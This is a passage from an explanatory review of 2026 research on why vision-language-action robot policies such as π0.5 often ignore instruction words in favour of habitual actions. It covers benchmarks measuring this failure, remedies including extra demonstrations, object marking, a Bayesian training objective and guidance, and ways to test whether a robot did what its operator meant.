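Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to π0.5's actions. Instructions accounted for 26–28% on LIBERO and 9.7% in the real scenes. Even a small share may have a large influence, because a single word can decide between two objects. Before π0.5 was trained on the robot tasks, commands for the same object produced similar internal activity in different scenes, but afterwards the middle layers grouped commands mainly by scene. The researchers don't claim that this change causes the failure.

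The internal evidence shows that the network has not lost the word, which the behavioural test couldn't establish. Repairs should therefore focus on how the network connects the word to the object and the action. But a probe can't show whether the stored word affects what the robot does. To find that out, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and observe the robot's behaviour.

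Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with world-action models in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. They first trained probes on the image, rather than the words, to tell whether each small patch showed the requested object. In a model that ignored commands, the probes were right 51.5% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. This rose to 77.5% after the model had trained on scenes with several possible commands.

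They propose that two signals compete in the image. One marks the object the policy habitually takes, and the other, I, marks the object the command names. To isolate I, they ran the same scene with a command for object A and a command for object B. Each time, they subtracted the activity at B from the activity at A, which gave the differences Δ_A and Δ_B. The objects' appearance and the habit are the same under both commands, so they cancel:

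I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

Strengthening I at the requested object raised one model's success on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. Moving the habit signal there instead raised it to 50.8%. Apparently, the stored command was already influencing the robot, but the habit outweighed it. Both methods require someone to identify the objects in the image first, so they are more useful for diagnosis than for running a robot.

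### Which commands get lost

Three benchmarks from 2026 show how the problem varies with the command and the training data. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, which sets 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some of the tasks involve objects that had only been part of the background. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the requested object, whether the robot completes the request, and whether it performs the old training task instead.

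The best of three models, π0.5, touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs, completed the request in 13.2% and performed the old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7%, 0.4% and 78.6%. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, which fits the idea of competing signals.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 altered instructions for LIBERO's layouts and sorted them by what had changed. π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of runs with the original 40 tasks and on 21.4% with the altered instructions.

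| What the instruction changed | π0.5's success |
|---|---|
| Opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 31.7% |
| Object to pick up | 29.3% |
| Which of two similar objects, identified by position | 11.0% |
| Destination | 0.0% |

In 260 runs, the robot never put an object in a newly requested place, such as on the stove instead of the plate. Only the original tasks had demonstrations, so the robot's lack of practice with the new movements could explain part of the gap between the original and altered tasks.

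*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also supplies training scenes with at least two feasible actions, only one of which fits the instruction, so the correct action depends on the instruction. The researchers trained π0.5 on such scenes and tested it on 100 new ones, each with a target and five other objects. It reached the requested object in 74% of the new scenes, and in 72% when the researchers swapped the target. Random choice among six objects would have given about 17%.

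The robot reached for an object even when it had nothing to do. It did so in all 100 scenes when the instruction was empty, and in 99 when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. It lifted something in about two thirds of these runs. Voice control makes this more serious, because a cough may produce an empty transcript and a misheard name may not match anything on the table.

A policy can also rely too much on the instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) addresses cases where a familiar instruction alone triggers a familiar movement, even though the scene requires a different one. A tester can check for this by keeping the instruction fixed and moving the objects. The proposed remedy is to train on mirrored scenes with the same instruction.

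### Making the words count

The most direct remedy is to train the policy on scenes where different commands require different actions, so that ignoring the words causes mistakes during training. Reinforcement learning can do this with a reward that depends on the command, as in the corridor. For imitation learning, someone has to recreate the scenes and record new demonstrations. *CAST* (2025) instead generates alternative instructions and matching actions for existing recordings.

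Ji and colleagues avoid collecting new demonstrations by adding a second training task, in which the network marks the parts of the image that show the requested object. This requires outlines of the objects in the training images. The components that do the marking aren't needed after training, so they don't slow the robot down.

Lian and colleagues change the training objective itself. By Bayes' rule,

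log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)] = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o)

where p(a | o) is what the policy would do from vision alone. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. If people ask for the cup and the plate equally often, the chance of guessing correctly from the scene is 0.5. It rises to 1 when an obedient arm moves towards the cup, a gain of log 1 − log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the arm always goes to the cup, seeing it move reveals nothing and the gain is 0. Training therefore favours actions that reveal the instruction. But if every recording with a cup asks for the cup, the chance is already 1, and no policy can gain anything. The objective can strengthen distinctions in the data, but it can't supply missing ones.

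Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and adjust its output. Their guidance compares the action predicted with the instruction to the action predicted from vision alone, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_vision + ω·(a_instruction − a_vision)

Suppose the cup is on the left and the plate is on the right. The policy would move the arm 10 cm left based on vision alone, and 4 cm left after the instruction "pick up the plate". The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right, but the arm still moves toward the cup. Multiplying this shift by ω = 3 gives −10 + 3 × 6 = 8, so the arm moves 8 cm to the right. Too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate, and the method has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the prediction. The vision-only prediction can come from the same network with an empty instruction or from a second network trained without instructions. *Stable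 Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combines a similar subtraction with many rewordings of each instruction.

The next table shows the recovery and main drawback for each remedy. The tests and models differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Success before | Success after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations, one altered task (Hou and Zhao) | 3.75% | 90% | 56 demonstrations |
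| New demonstrations, five altered tasks | 0% | 28% | 300 demonstrations |
| The same five tasks, mixed with 40 original tasks | 0% | 4% | about 2,000 demonstrations |
| Marking the requested object, on LIBERO-CF (Ji and colleagues) | 5.1% | 65.1% | outlines of objects in training images |
| Bayesian objective, on the SimplerEnv benchmark (Lian and colleagues) | 55.2% | 66.5% | slightly longer training |
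| Guidance with one network, on LIBERO-CF (Fang and colleagues) | 13.2% | 16.8% | 127 ms per prediction instead of 80 |
| Guidance with a second network, on LIBERO-CF | 13.2% | 21.7% | 133 ms, and nearly twice the memory |

New demonstrations worked well for a single task, which a policy can memorise, but much less well for several. Marking the object produced the largest gain on LIBERO-CF. With the stronger form of guidance, π0.5 still performed the old training task in 36.2% of runs, more often than the requested one. The SimplerEnv figures don't come from an instruction-swap test. In a closer check, the Bayesian objective raised success from 59.2% to 80.8% on a real arm that had learned to pick up four different vegetables in the same scene.

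Guidance can also be combined with demonstrations. On four real tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with neither, and in 8 of 40 with guidance alone. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 22 trials without guidance and 30 with it. Another option is to have a different model choose the target. Li and colleagues tried this in three scenes where a policy had never followed every command on its own. With a vision-language agent choosing, the policy followed every command in 16 of 30 arrangements.

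### Obeying the words and doing what the operator meant

These tests check whether the robot does what the operator said, which may differ from what the operator meant. If an operator says "plate" but means the bowl, a robot that brings the plate passes, while one that stops to ask may fail. The tests also focus on what the robot does and measure little about how it does it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and reports that current models, including some designed to follow instructions better, are consistently limited in following the second kind.

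To check whether an agent did what the operator meant, testers need evidence beyond the command itself of what the operator wanted. They can ask the operator afterwards, as Krening and Feigh did in their test of spoken advice. The answers can reveal unstated wishes, such as not spilling the coffee. But a rating may also reflect the person's general impression of the agent or, as with the students who ranked game agents, the order of testing.

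Other people can judge recordings instead, as they did for some of SIMA 2's tasks. Independent judges have no stake in the result and can apply one standard to many systems. But they would need to know something about the operator's situation to tell that "the cup" meant the clean one.

The third option is to set the goal before anyone speaks and compare the result with it. Röder's simulated operator had such a goal even when it named the wrong cube, so a robot that followed the mistaken command literally failed. SpeechGym's simulated caller also had one. The drone recordings in VoiceStick come close to this with human speakers, since each guide chose their own words to direct the pilot to a target. A test of intent could use the classifier to fly the drone and measure whether it reached that target.

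A goal fixed in advance makes scoring objective, but the tester chooses it, and the person speaking may not care about it. If the tester writes the goal down, people may also read it aloud. Showing them a picture of how the table should look at the end would avoid that. The tester could then score each run twice, once against the picture and once against the spoken instruction.

Suppose the robot obeys the words in 88 of 100 runs and produces the pictured arrangement in 80 of those, as well as in 4 of the other 12. It scores 88% for obedience and 84% for intent. In eight runs it followed the command but got the wrong result, because the command expressed the goal badly. In four it departed from the words but got the right result, either by working out what the person meant or by luck. The tester could tell these two explanations apart by repeating the same commands with a different picture,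 because a robot that had been lucky, or that always produces the same arrangement, would then fail.
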